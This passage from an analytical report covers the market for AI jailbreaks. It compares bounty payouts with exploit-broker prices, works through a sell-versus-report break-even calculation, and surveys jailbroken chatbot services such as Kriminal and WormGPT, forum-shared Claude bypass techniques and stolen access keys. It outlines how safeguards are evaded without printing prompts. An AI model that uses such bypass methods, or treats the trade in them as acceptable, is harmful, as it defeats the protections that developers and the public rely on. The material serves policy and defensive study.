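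Contestants kept succeeding at roughly the same rate per attempt throughout the contest. The rate should have fallen if they had been using up a limited stock of flaws. The sponsors paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attack, though many of the attacks were probably variations on one another, since the organisers had removed only exact duplicates.

The attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their hidden instructions, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Because these conditions favored the attackers, Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. A small group of skilled people also accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes.

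That group may be getting smaller. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has added training for beginners, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become competent fairly quickly. He has an interest in saying so, because his business depends on a steady supply of contestants.

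### From hours to a price

The 50 hours from Anthropic's public challenge leave out the time spent by everyone who failed, so multiplying them by a specialist's hourly rate would understate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has made a similar calculation to show what its bounty is worth per hour.

Participants in the challenge spent about 3,700 hours in total. That works out to about 925 hours for each of the four sets of eight answers, and all 3,700 for the one clearly universal jailbreak. The four winners spent only about 200 of those hours, an average of 50 each. A buyer who already knew who the best people were might therefore pay for closer to 50 hours of work, whereas one who hired contestants at random would have to pay for the failures as well. The cost of finding a jailbreak depends heavily on access to a few talented people, who are also the people a bounty most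 needs to attract.

The winners' average time also could not have been much higher, however strong the classifiers were, because the contest lasted a week and anyone who needed 150 hours had almost no chance of finishing.

Feedback made the contestants' work easier. Anthropic points out that the grader told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas a person planning an attack would have to follow the instructions and see what happened. A buyer who can't tell a good answer from a merely plausible one can't judge the quality of a jailbreak, and so has reason to offer less for it.

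A jailbreak could be easier or harder to find on the live service than in the contest. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it deployed in 2025 were smaller than those in the challenge and designed to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. But the company left the classifiers unchanged during the contest, while on a live service it can retrain them within days. Contestants also averaged about 80 chats an hour, or about 4,000 over 50 hours. Someone who sent that many suspicious messages from an ordinary account would risk losing the account long before succeeding.

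Contests also exclude some of the cheapest methods. According to Gray Swan, the Arena's general rules in 2025 required people to write every attack by hand and prohibited scripts and bots. Criminals don't have to follow such rules, and the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers used automated tools. As these tools improve, hours of human effort will become a less accurate measure of cost.

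Knowing exactly how much a jailbreak cost to find would not be enough to determine its price. A seller can copy it for free and sell it to many people until the developer blocks it, so he doesn't have to recover the whole cost from one buyer. Buyers can also choose another model. If FAR.AI's estimates are right, someone who wants help with a cyberattack could jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for a small fraction of $14,000. He would pay more for a jailbreak of Fable 5 only if he needed something the weaker models couldn't do.

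## Exploit brokers and the economics of selling instead of reporting

A jailbreak may take 50 hours or more to find, but its price depends on who wants to buy it. In the established market for ordinary software exploits, brokers advertise what they want and publish their highest prices. Some offer millions of dollars, far more than the $50,000 OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. Those prices are a poor guide to what a jailbreak would sell for, because brokers' customers pay for things most jailbreaks can't provide.

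### How a broker deal works

Crowdfense, a broker founded in 2017, tests the exploits it buys and improves them before offering them to "a carefully selected group of global institutional customers", according to SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days*. Finders can sell through it to customers they could hardly approach on their own, and those customers get exploits that have been checked.

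Brokers offer the highest prices for full chains, which combine the several exploits an attacker usually needs to get through a modern phone's layers of protection and take it over. The most valuable chains are "zero-click", which work without the phone's owner opening a link or doing anything else. Finders can also sell part of a chain, and Security Affairs quotes Crowdfense as pricing partial chains proportionally.

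Crowdfense pays its top prices for exclusive exploits that nobody has reported before. Exclusivity means the finder may not sell the exploit to anyone else or tell the vendor about the flaw. Each extra user of the exploit increases the risk that the vendor will notice an attack and release a patch.

A broker can't easily check whether a finder has kept such a promise, but it can hold back some of the money. In contracts described in a recent American prosecution, a Russian broker promised Peter Williams, an executive at a defence contractor, a first payment once it had confirmed that his code worked, and further payments if the code kept working (Zero Day, *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*, 2025). In June 2025 it agreed to pay $500,000 for one tool, with $300,000 in a lump sum and two later payments of $100,000 each. A seller who secretly reported the flaw would risk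 losing the last $200,000.

Williams also agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Exploits need maintenance because a routine software update can break them, even if the vendor doesn't know about the flaw. The seller then has to adjust the code or work around the patch.

Even when a finder promises exclusivity, the broker can sell copies of the exploit to several customers, including ones that aren't intelligence agencies. NDAY Security, which tests companies' defences, announced that it would add a Crowdfense feed of exploits for already known flaws to its product in 2026. Those exploits help defenders check whether they have installed the right patches, but are probably worth much less to an intelligence agency than an exploit for a secret flaw.

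### What brokers advertise

Crowdfense's top listed price in April 2024 was $9 million, three times its top price in 2019 (SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*). SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* gives the prices for individual products. In September 2023, Operation Zero, the firm that bought from Williams, offered up to $20 million for full exploit chains on phones (SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*). For comparison, the table includes a price list from about 2017 by the broker Zerodium and the rewards Apple offers people who report flaws to it.

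| Buyer | What it wants | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Zero-click full chain delivered by text message | Up to $9 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | iPhone zero-day | $5–7 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Android zero-day | Up to $5 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | iMessage or WhatsApp zero-day | $3–5 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Safari zero-day | Up to $3.5 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Chrome zero-day | Up to $3 million |
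| Operation Zero, 2023 | Full chain for iPhone or Android | Up to $20 million |
| Zerodium, about 2017 | Zero-click takeover of an iPhone | Up to $1.5 million |
| Zerodium, about 2017 | Messaging or e-mail app exploit | $500,000 |
| Apple's own bounty | Zero-click chain | Up to $2 million, previously $1 million |
| Apple's own bounty | One-click chain | Up to $1 million, previously $250,000 |

Security Affairs' *Zerodium payouts for Messaging, Email App Exploits are $500,000* calls the $1.5 million item a "remote iPhone jailbreak". A phone jailbreak removes the manufacturer's restrictions on what the owner can install or change, and does not involve AI models. At the time, Zerodium had also raised its price for an exploit that runs code in Chrome from $80,000 to $150,000, according to Wccftech. Crowdfense's $3 million is 20 times that $150,000, but may be for a more complete attack.

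Crowdfense offers 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's listed maximum for a comparable iPhone exploit. Apple evidently receives reports without matching brokers' prices, since people who report to Apple can talk about their work afterwards and don't have to wonder who is using it. But the gap is wide enough to tempt someone who cares mainly about money.

Advertised prices are maximums and also serve as publicity. A broker loses nothing by offering $20 million for something nobody brings it. The Williams contracts, which were for much smaller sums, are unusually good evidence because actual payments rarely become public.

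None of the lists, as these outlets described them, includes AI models or jailbreaks. A broker might still buy a jailbreak. Crowdfense's 2024 programme covers "Enterprise Software", which could include some AI products, and brokers may make private offers for things they don't advertise.

The US government's announcement *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026) alleges that Operation Zero tried to develop ways of extracting personal information and other sensitive data that people had uploaded to AI applications. This allegation is the closest thing to a known interest in AI among exploit brokers. Brokers' customers have always wanted to steal other people's data. An ordinary software bug or a prompt injection might let them do that, but getting a model to answer forbidden questions would not.

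### Peter Williams

Williams's case may be weak evidence that underpaid security experts sell what they should have reported. He was a security expert who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining the company that became Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris. But Trenchant makes hacking tools and sells them only to the US government and selected allies.

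According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight components of those tools from 2022 to 2025. He copied them to a portable hard drive, removed anything that identified him or his employer, and sold them to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor. The broker agreed to pay about $240,000 for the first. In a December 2023 contract, it promised $2 million for another, a price consistent with a bounty it had advertised, according to the court document.

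A former general manager for a U.S. defense contractor received only $1.3 million from contracts worth up to $4 million, or about $500,000 per component, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Some of the rest was presumably for later instalments and support that he never got to provide. Still, a broker may pay only part of its headline price, which matters to a seller comparing that price with a bounty.

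Williams later recognised that a South Korean broker had code he had written and sold, but he still sold at least one more tool. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its software, and it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. A subordinate lost his job while Williams continued selling. FBI agents confronted Williams with the evidence in August 2025, and he confessed.

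He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets and in February 2026 was sentenced to 87 months in prison. Zero Day reported that a judge later ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth to the company.

Williams was an insider who stole the tools from his employer. They weren't his to report, so no bounty, however large, would have given him a legitimate way to make money from them. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the period of the thefts. Prosecutors attributed the thefts to a desire for a better lifestyle, while his lawyer and family spoke of depression and money troubles.

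The charges were also about theft. A researcher who found the same flaws independently would not have stolen trade secrets, though he might have broken export controls by selling to a Russian firm. Williams's lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the Russian government would get the tools. This argument is hard to accept because the U.S. Department of Justice says the broker openly advertised the Russian government as a customer.

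The Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of Williams's sentencing, so researchers and others in the United States generally can't do business with it, no matter who found the flaw. It also sanctioned a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operates from the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* notes that Operation Zero let customers use its exploits for any kind of attack, including ransomware.

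### Whether a jailbreak suits this trade

If a government buys a phone exploit and uses it in an attack that leaves few traces, the phone's owner and manufacturer may never learn of it. A jailbreak of a commercial model, by contrast, passes through the developer's servers every time someone uses it. The developer can keep a copy of the prompt, examine it later and block the technique for everyone, without waiting for customers to install an update.

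Besides the classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, Anthropic runs more powerful ones on stored conversations, where speed and computing use matter less. These may flag a jailbreak a few hours or days after it gets past the first set. But storing a conversation does not help until something flags it, and a patient user might spread their questions over many accounts.

The risk of discovery would make instalments unattractive to a jailbreak seller. Suppose, using invented figures, that a buyer pays $10,000 at the end of each month in which the technique still works. The seller can expect about $190,000 in total if the technique has a 95% chance of surviving each month, but only $10,000 if the chance is 50%. This is why a flaw that remains secret for years can be worth much more than one the vendor might find next week.

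Jailbreaks are also hard to test before a sale. A broker can try a phone exploit on a phone in its own office, but to confirm that a jailbreak works on Claude, it has to send the jailbreak to Anthropic, which may detect and block it. If the seller hands over the text first, the buyer may copy it and refuse to pay.

Exclusivity would be hard to enforce because a jailbreak can be a few paragraphs of text. Software exploits are also easy to copy, but they need maintenance, so a buyer has some reason to stay on good terms with the seller. The buyer of a working prompt may not need the seller again until the developer blocks it. Until then, the buyer can resell it, and the original seller will have trouble proving who leaked it.

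Jailbreaks are easy to copy, which suits a seller who wants many customers at a low price, and several of those offered for sale so far have been cheap. Such a seller gives up secrecy to sell more copies. A technique that works on several companies' models also helps, because the seller can advertise to more people and keep selling after one developer has blocked it. A broker might pay extra for that resilience too.

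The brokers' usual customers may not want jailbreaks. An intelligence agency can use a phone exploit to read a particular person's messages, while a jailbreak gives it a model that refuses fewer requests. The agency may already have such a model, either through an arrangement with a developer or by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The most plausible exception is hacking, where an agency that can't get unrestricted access to the best models might pay well for a reliable way past their cyber safeguards.

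Flaws that let an outsider hijack someone else's AI agent fit the existing exploit trade better than jailbreaks do. An attacker can use them to steal a victim's valuable data, and may not need an account with the developer. Brokers will have more reason to buy these flaws as companies give agents access to e-mail and internal files, but such purchases would not be evidence of a market in jailbreaks.

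### Legal buyers other than the developer

Someone who finds a flaw that the developer won't pay for can sometimes sell it legitimately to a third party. Mozilla runs 0DIN, which pays for flaws in other companies' models and builds security products from what it learns. Information about a jailbreak too narrow to meet OpenAI's or Anthropic's definition of universal can still help 0DIN's customers test or protect the models they use.

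Unlike a single developer, a company selling protection for many models can profit from a report on a flaw that affects all of them. But 0DIN's products are more attractive while a flaw remains open, so its incentives aren't identical to the public's, and it matters how soon the affected developer gets the details.

The security company Trend Micro runs Zero Day Initiative, which has a similar role in ordinary software. Trend Micro (2026) describes it as the world's largest bug bounty that isn't tied to one vendor. It holds the hacking contest Pwn2Own, where researchers attack widely used products, and keeps the details of the flaws confidential until a disclosure period has passed. It reports flaws to the vendor, whereas Operation Zero sells them to its customers.

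Pwn2Own introduced an AI category at its Berlin event in 2025 and held the event again on 14–16 May 2026. One of the first findings in the category was a use-after-free bug, in which a program continues to use memory after releasing it. This is a decades-old type of programming mistake rather than a jailbreak, and it relates to AI only because it affects software people use to build AI systems.

The contests can also be hard for newcomers to enter. Zero Day Initiative's 2026 rules require contestants to have already earned at least $15,000 from its bounties, though the organiser can make up to ten exceptions. Each entry must be a separate exploit chain. A hobbyist who is good at using prompts to bypass models' safeguards would probably have neither the required earnings nor the right kind of flaw.

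### The finder's choice

A simple calculation helps show when selling would pay better than reporting. Reporting a jailbreak is worth pB + R to the finder, and selling it is worth qV − L:

- B is the size of the bounty.
- p is the chance that the developer pays it.
- R is the value of anything else the finder gains by reporting, such as credit or a job offer.
- V is the total sale price.
- q is the chance that the sale goes through and the finder gets the money.
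- L is the expected penalty for selling, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost.

Selling pays better than reporting if the sale price V is greater than (pB + R + L) ÷ q, where p is the chance of collecting the bounty B, R is the value of reporting's other benefits, L is the expected penalty for selling, and q is the chance of completing a sale. In the following example, only the bounty, OpenAI's $50,000, is a real figure. The finder has a 50% chance of collecting it and the same chance of completing a sale. Reporting has no other benefits, and the expected penalty is $10,000, such as a 10% chance of losing $100,000. Reporting is then worth $25,000, and selling pays better only if the price is above $70,000.

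Someone barred from the bounty has no reward to give up, so under the same assumptions he would come out ahead at any price above $20,000. "Barred" here includes people the developer rejected, people who refuse to sign the NDA, and people whose jailbreak is on a subject the bounty doesn't cover.

The table shows how the break-even price changes with the finder's chance of payment and the size of the bounty. The other assumptions stay the same.

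| Chance of getting the bounty | Break-even price, $50,000 bounty | Break-even price, $100,000 bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $110,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 0% (barred) | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Whether a bounty is too low depends on how likely the finder is to receive it. Doubling it makes a big difference to someone who expects to be paid, but none to someone who can't apply. If a finder thinks he has only a 10% chance of receiving a $100,000 bounty, doubling it adds $10,000 to his break-even price, while raising his chance to 50% adds $40,000. In his case, the developer would do more good by publishing clearer rules or accepting more applicants than by doubling the bounty.

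Other legal buyers matter for the same reason. If 0DIN offered the barred finder a 50% chance of $10,000 (also an invented sum), his break-even price would rise from $20,000 to $30,000. By accepting, he would also avoid the expected penalty. A legal buyer could therefore keep some people out of the illicit market even if it paid much less than OpenAI.

In this example, each extra dollar of expected penalty raises the break-even price by two dollars, because the seller bears the risk even if the sale falls through. But selling a prompt may not be a crime everywhere, and a seller in another country may expect no punishment. With L at zero, the barred finder would gain from a sale at any price.

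The calculation uses a single sum for the sale price, but a jailbreak seller may have many customers. At $50 a copy, he would need 400 sales to reach $20,000 and 1,400 to reach $70,000. He might not make that many before a buyer posted the prompt publicly or the developer noticed hundreds of accounts using it.

Some finders will also try to sell a jailbreak first and report it for a bounty when sales slow down. A broker can discourage this by paying in instalments. A forum seller with hundreds of small customers has no such obligation to them, and the developer may not find out that the person claiming the bounty has already sold the technique. The seller still risks being caught, since Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks on black markets.

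People don't choose purely on this basis. Many would refuse to sell a biological jailbreak at any price, and some would report it for nothing. Others are bad at estimating risk. Williams would have had to think his chance of getting caught was extremely low for $1.3 million to seem worth risking seven years in prison. The formula is useful for working out which change would affect an undecided finder, but much less useful for predicting how many people will sell.

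### Why Anthropic thinks a black-market purchase is unlikely

Anthropic considered this trade in its safeguards report of May 2025. Public jailbreaks were its main concern, but it also looked at the possibility that someone planning a weapon would buy a secret one on the black market. It judged this unlikely because several conditions would all have to hold:

- The seller would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty participants, other testers or people who publish jailbreaks.
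- He would have to sell it only to people who would not reveal it to Anthropic, including for the bounty.
- That small group of buyers would have to include the person planning the weapon.
- The buyer would have to accept the additional risk of detection that comes with an illicit purchase.

This argument is good for any single jailbreak but weaker for the market as a whole, because the chances add up. If each secret jailbreak had an independent 1% chance of reaching such a person, the chance that at least one did would be about 5% for five jailbreaks and about 40% for 50. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on such jailbreaks being rare. In 2025 its testers had found only a very small number that worked against the classifiers, which supports the lower figure.

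However, rarity makes the timing condition easier to meet. If very few people can find a universal jailbreak, someone who finds one may have it to himself for a long time. A seller as skilled as the outside experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers could have been ahead of everyone in the company's bounty.

The seller would still have to avoid the company's monitoring while his customers used the jailbreak. That is probably a bigger obstacle than competition from other finders, especially for a buyer who needs dozens of answers over several weeks. Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate for its monitoring in the report, so outsiders can't say how long a careful customer would go undetected.

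The exploit trade gives mixed evidence on whether a small group of buyers would keep the secret. Williams's code reached another broker even though exclusivity is very valuable in that business, and somebody eventually noticed. But his first sale was in April 2022, and his employer learned only in October 2024 that a component had leaked. He may have sold that component after the first sale, so the delay could have been shorter than two and a half years. Even a few months would be enough for the project Anthropic fears, unless Anthropic's own monitoring caught the jailbreak sooner.

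A bounty makes it harder to sell a jailbreak widely. Anyone who buys a copy for $100 has an incentive to report it to Anthropic, which now offers up to $35,000, so a sensible seller would have to charge a lot and choose customers carefully. However, this works only if buyers can collect the bounty. Most would be outside Anthropic's private programme, so they have much less reason to report the jailbreak than the maximum reward suggests.

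Anthropic has better reason to doubt that the buyers would include someone planning a biological attack. Professional brokers vet their customers and mostly prefer institutions. An anonymous seller may sell to anyone, but each additional buyer makes the jailbreak less likely to stay secret. Demand is also small. Anthropic pointed out that its classifiers covered only a few applications, and that people with legitimate reasons to work on blocked subjects could apply for an exemption. Most people who want a jailbreak for fraud or sexual content would not need to defeat a biology classifier.

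Anthropic's 2025 argument concerned CBRN weapons, so it isn't evidence that a black market in cyber jailbreaks is unlikely. Anthropic's newer cyber safeguards also interfere with routine security work, so they affect far more people, some of whom have money to spend. A seller with a reliable cyber jailbreak could find customers who would never consider making a weapon.

The extra risk of detection would deter some buyers. They have to contact a stranger, who may be a fraud or an undercover investigator, and send a traceable payment. Williams used a false name, encrypted messages and cryptocurrency, moved the money through several accounts before cashing it out, and was able to continue for about three years. Someone determined to kill large numbers of people is already accepting much greater risks, so the danger of buying a prompt may not deter him.

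Someone looking to buy a jailbreak might also consider a stolen access key. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the classifiers, and a thief could try to steal one of their keys. A stolen key would give better answers than most jailbreaks because the user wouldn't have to disguise his questions. Anthropic hires outside firms to look for such keys as well as for jailbreaks. If the keys were easy to buy, they would hold down the price of jailbreaks without making anyone safer.

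### Whether $520 an hour is enough

In the same report, Anthropic put its rewards at $1,500 to $26,000. The top figure is slightly above the $25,000 maximum it had advertised for its bounty round that month. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour at the top rate. At the current maximum of $35,000, that person would earn $700 an hour.

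Very few participants can expect to earn that much. At the minimum reward, 50 hours of work would bring in $30 an hour, and most people who try find nothing. Average pay across all participants' time in the public challenge would have been about $28 an hour if each of the four complete sets of answers had earned $26,000, or $7 if only the one clearly universal jailbreak had. A newcomer can't ignore these averages, although someone who knows he is talented may reasonably do so.

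Hourly pay affects whether people start looking for jailbreaks, a decision they make before choosing between selling and reporting. Someone who has found a jailbreak has already spent the hours, so he'll compare the bounty with what a buyer would give him. Even a bounty that works out to $520 an hour would not stop a sale if someone offered him $200,000, and one that works out to $30 an hour might be plenty if nobody else wanted to buy.

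Anthropic accepted that its bounty could fail in this way. It wrote that evidence that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid "may undermine the efficacy" of the programme, and it promised to compare their value with its payments. Its hired investigators would look for black markets and reports of sales, and it would track the number of active bounty participants. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, a senior official would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

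Anthropic committed only to reviewing the bounty. It said that higher payments, recruiting more researchers and restructuring the programme were examples of possible responses, not commitments. It has since raised its maximum reward by $9,000, but hasn't linked the increase to any evidence of jailbreaks selling for more.

It would be difficult to find out what jailbreaks sell for. Investigators can see the prices in public advertisements, but these are likely to be for cheap jailbreaks with many customers. They have little chance of seeing an expensive jailbreak sold privately, which is the kind of sale that would show the $35,000 bounty was too low. A review that found only cheap offers might wrongly conclude that the bounty was more than enough.

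## What has been seen for sale, and who sells it

Most of the cheap offers that investigators can see are not offers of a jailbreak. Sellers on Telegram, criminal forums and the open web use words like "jailbroken" and "uncensored" for four different products:

- a jailbreak technique, usually some text that buyers use on their own accounts
- a subscription to a chatbot that runs on a jailbroken model
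- access to an ordinary AI account that the seller has stolen or is reselling
- a model without safeguards that buyers can run on their own hardware

Only the sale of a jailbreak technique resembles the sale of a software vulnerability, so a developer's jailbreak bounty can compete only with that kind of sale. Subscribers to a service pay for its answers and may never see the prompt that produces them. The buyer of a stolen account usually gets the same safeguards its owner had.

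The security company ThreatDown (2026) sorts most criminal AI products into three types: mainstream models jailbroken to remove their safeguards, legitimate services resold at a markup, and scams in which the seller takes the money and disappears.

### Jailbreaks sold as text

ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* has the most specific recent observations of jailbreaks on offer. The company gathered its information up to 16 June 2026 from public sources, its own data and direct contact with criminals. On 8 June a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and GLM. The seller gave no prices. ZeroFox doesn't report testing the jailbreaks or seeing anyone buy one, and it warns that it can't always verify what it collects.

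The claim to have jailbreaks for six companies' models is quite believable for ordinary subjects, since FAR.AI found some leading models easy to jailbreak. It would be impressive if the jailbreaks worked on the subjects that the best classifiers guard.

ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. A day after the release, a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions on security topics. He shared a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file, and ZeroFox mentions no charge. He also claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt, which proves little because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

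It isn't clear that either person gave up a bounty. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 opened weeks later, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave confirm that it doesn't pay. The Telegram seller might have earned up to $35,000 for the Claude jailbreak, but only if it also worked on biology and Anthropic had admitted the seller to its private programme.

Published prices for a technique sold on its own are rare. The security firm Group-IB reports prices of no more than about $30 for jailbreak instructions. At $30 each, a seller would need 1,167 customers to match Anthropic's top reward. Someone with a jailbreak that qualified for that reward would have little reason to sell it so cheaply, so these instructions are probably common ones that no bounty would cover.

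Many of these techniques also don't work. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes a year of monitoring forums, Telegram, code repositories and private messages, up to July 2026. She says early jailbreak prompts were mostly unverified and often failed. One ChatGPT prompt had been available for free in a forum post since 2023. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) likewise found that copy-and-paste jailbreaks were becoming less effective. Old prompts are therefore nearly worthless, but the price of a new one that works could rise.

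According to IT Brew's account of research by Open Measures, which monitors fringe platforms, people discover jailbreaking on 4chan, develop techniques together on Discord and go to Telegram to sell. They use X for promotion, although Aliapoulios called his reading of that platform more subjective than data-driven. The article gives no prices or number of sellers. Its one example of a Telegram sale involves stolen company data, so some of the "wares" in its headline may not be jailbreaks.

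Many criminals don't seem to need to buy a technique. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco researchers studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The hackers had used simple jailbreaks while writing malware and looking for vulnerabilities. Because they were careless enough to expose their own records, they may not be representative of more skilled attackers, who might use better techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which suggests that it prefers teaching the skill to paying for it.

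### Subscriptions to jailbroken chatbots

WormGPT, one of the first criminal chatbots, appeared in 2023 and ran on a freely available model from the research group EleutherAI. Its creator soon shut it down and, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed the bad publicity. Other sellers have used the name since. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says the modern versions share no code with the original.

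Cato Networks, another security company, examined two of these newer versions in 2025. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Their sellers had advertised them on the same criminal forum, the Grok version in February 2025 and the Mixtral version in October 2024. Enterprise Security Tech reports that Cato's researchers got the Grok version to reveal its instructions, and that it could produce phishing e-mails and code for stealing passwords.

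Services of this type typically cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, according to The Record, and some sellers charge €5,000 for a private installation. The annual plan saves money only if the service lasts more than about six to nine months, which is risky because so many of these services disappear.

Cato researcher Vitaly Simonovich said neither product exploited a vulnerability in Grok or Mixtral. The sellers had written instructions telling each model to behave differently. xAI could look for those instructions and cut off the accounts that use them, but Mistral can't do the same for copies of Mixtral on other people's computers. The sellers had no bounty to turn down, since neither developer was known to pay for jailbreaks.

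Kriminal is a more recent service that anyone can find through Google. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* lists a free tier and four paid ones:

| Monthly price | Approximate messages included | Price per message |
|---|---|---|
| $12.99 | 200 | 6.5 cents |
| $34.99 | 600 | 5.8 cents |
| $59.99 | 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| $99.00 | 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

The most expensive plan costs more per message than the one below it, but it adds four specialised assistants for work such as writing exploits and creating false identities.

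ThreatDown found evidence that Kriminal is a jailbroken version of Grok, although its sellers tell customers that it isn't a jailbroken version of someone else's model. The website's code names Grok as the main model. When the researchers asked, the chatbot also said it was Grok, and it gave them the instructions that switch off the safeguards. The code lists versions of Grok 3 and the chatbot claimed to be Grok 4, but both point to the same developer.

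The evidence that Kriminal also uses Claude is weaker. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that Claude appears in the code, but the code doesn't show how Kriminal got access to Claude, and the chatbot didn't confirm using it. SiliconANGLE reports that neither company has said publicly whether it has acted against the accounts behind the service.

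ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools of its kind. Kriminal's website listed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but nobody has verified these figures. If they are accurate, that is about eight messages per user. The cheapest paid plan includes 200 a month, so most of those users probably tried the free version and left.

Xanthorox is more expensive, at $300 a month. Ciancaglini and Sancho examined it for Trend Micro in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. Its operator claims to run an uncensored model on his own equipment, but they found strong signs that the service secretly passes requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. They found no criminals running homegrown models on dedicated hardware. KawaiiGPT, a free alternative, also relies on commercial models.

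A subscription makes it harder for buyers to copy the jailbreak and resell it, because they see only the answers. If the developer blocks the technique, the operator can replace it or switch to another model, and customers may not notice. The secrecy isn't very strong, though, since researchers got both Kriminal and one version of WormGPT to output their instructions.

Operators of these services are unlikely to respond much to higher bounties, because they profit from convenience and anonymity and can replace the jailbreak they use. An operator who reported it for a reward could resume selling subscriptions after finding another jailbreak.

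### From a free tutorial to a product

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller called Trim. Maor, who works for Cato Networks, based the account on two posts on a criminal forum. In the first, Trim gave away six techniques for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards and claimed that his income depended on them. He said he was new to the forum and wanted to earn its members' trust. Another member replied with technical details and confirmed that the methods worked.

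Trim returned on 21 June 2026 with a tool that scans websites for vulnerabilities. He said it used Claude Opus 4.8, Z.ai's GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning programs. Maor dates Trim's first post, the tutorial, to 13 March, 100 days before the tool appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* gives 31 March, but Maor's date is probably right because his is the original account.

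It also isn't clear that Trim has sold anything. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money from the tool. Maor describes it as "commercially deployed", but he reports no price, no paying customer and no test of the scanner. Most of the scanner's components are well-known programs that security professionals use legitimately, so even if a customer was happy with it, the jailbreak might have contributed little.

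Maor puts great weight on Trim's claim that he had adapted a leaked system prompt from Fable 5. He calls the system prompt the main mechanism that tells the model what it must never do. But Anthropic also relies on training and on separate classifiers, which still work after someone has read the prompt. The "leak" would therefore have helped Trim much less than Maor suggests, even if it contained something Anthropic hadn't published.

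Trim could not have expected a bounty from Anthropic for his methods, because they helped with hacking, not biology. He published them for free, apparently to build a reputation among criminals, much as security researchers publish findings for professional credit. A large bounty for cyber jailbreaks might have tempted him, but we can't tell whether he had anything new enough to earn it.

### Stolen accounts and unlocked models

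Trim also told readers of the tutorial where to buy access keys for Claude for $4. Sophos's *AI in the underground* describes other sellers offering keys to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, sometimes through shared accounts. Two of the sellers were new to the forums but quickly attracted interest and endorsements. Sophos's researchers didn't validate many of the claims they collected.

At $4, a key is far cheaper than most subscriptions, but it may stop working as soon as the real owner or the developer notices. Axios reports that some of the hackers whose records Cisco studied also appeared to be using companies' compromised accounts. Buyers still had to get around the safeguards themselves, unless the account belonged to one of the few customers with an exemption. Some sellers may just be offering cheap or anonymous access to people with no interest in jailbreaking.

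Models without safeguards are often free. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, whose creators had labelled them with terms such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", according to SiliconANGLE. Together they had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. That total doesn't show how many people used them, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. Many users will have had harmless reasons.

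The main drawback of uncensored open models is quality. According to Check Point Research, criminals who try to run their own models keep finding commercial ones more productive. Larger open models are better, but they need expensive computers. Trim put the cost of renting a server for an uncensored version of GLM-5 at $3 an hour, so $99, the price of Kriminal's top plan, would pay for 33 hours. Still, many buyers have little reason to pay for a jailbreak when they can get a free or cheap model that never refuses.

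### Whether buyers pay, and what they get

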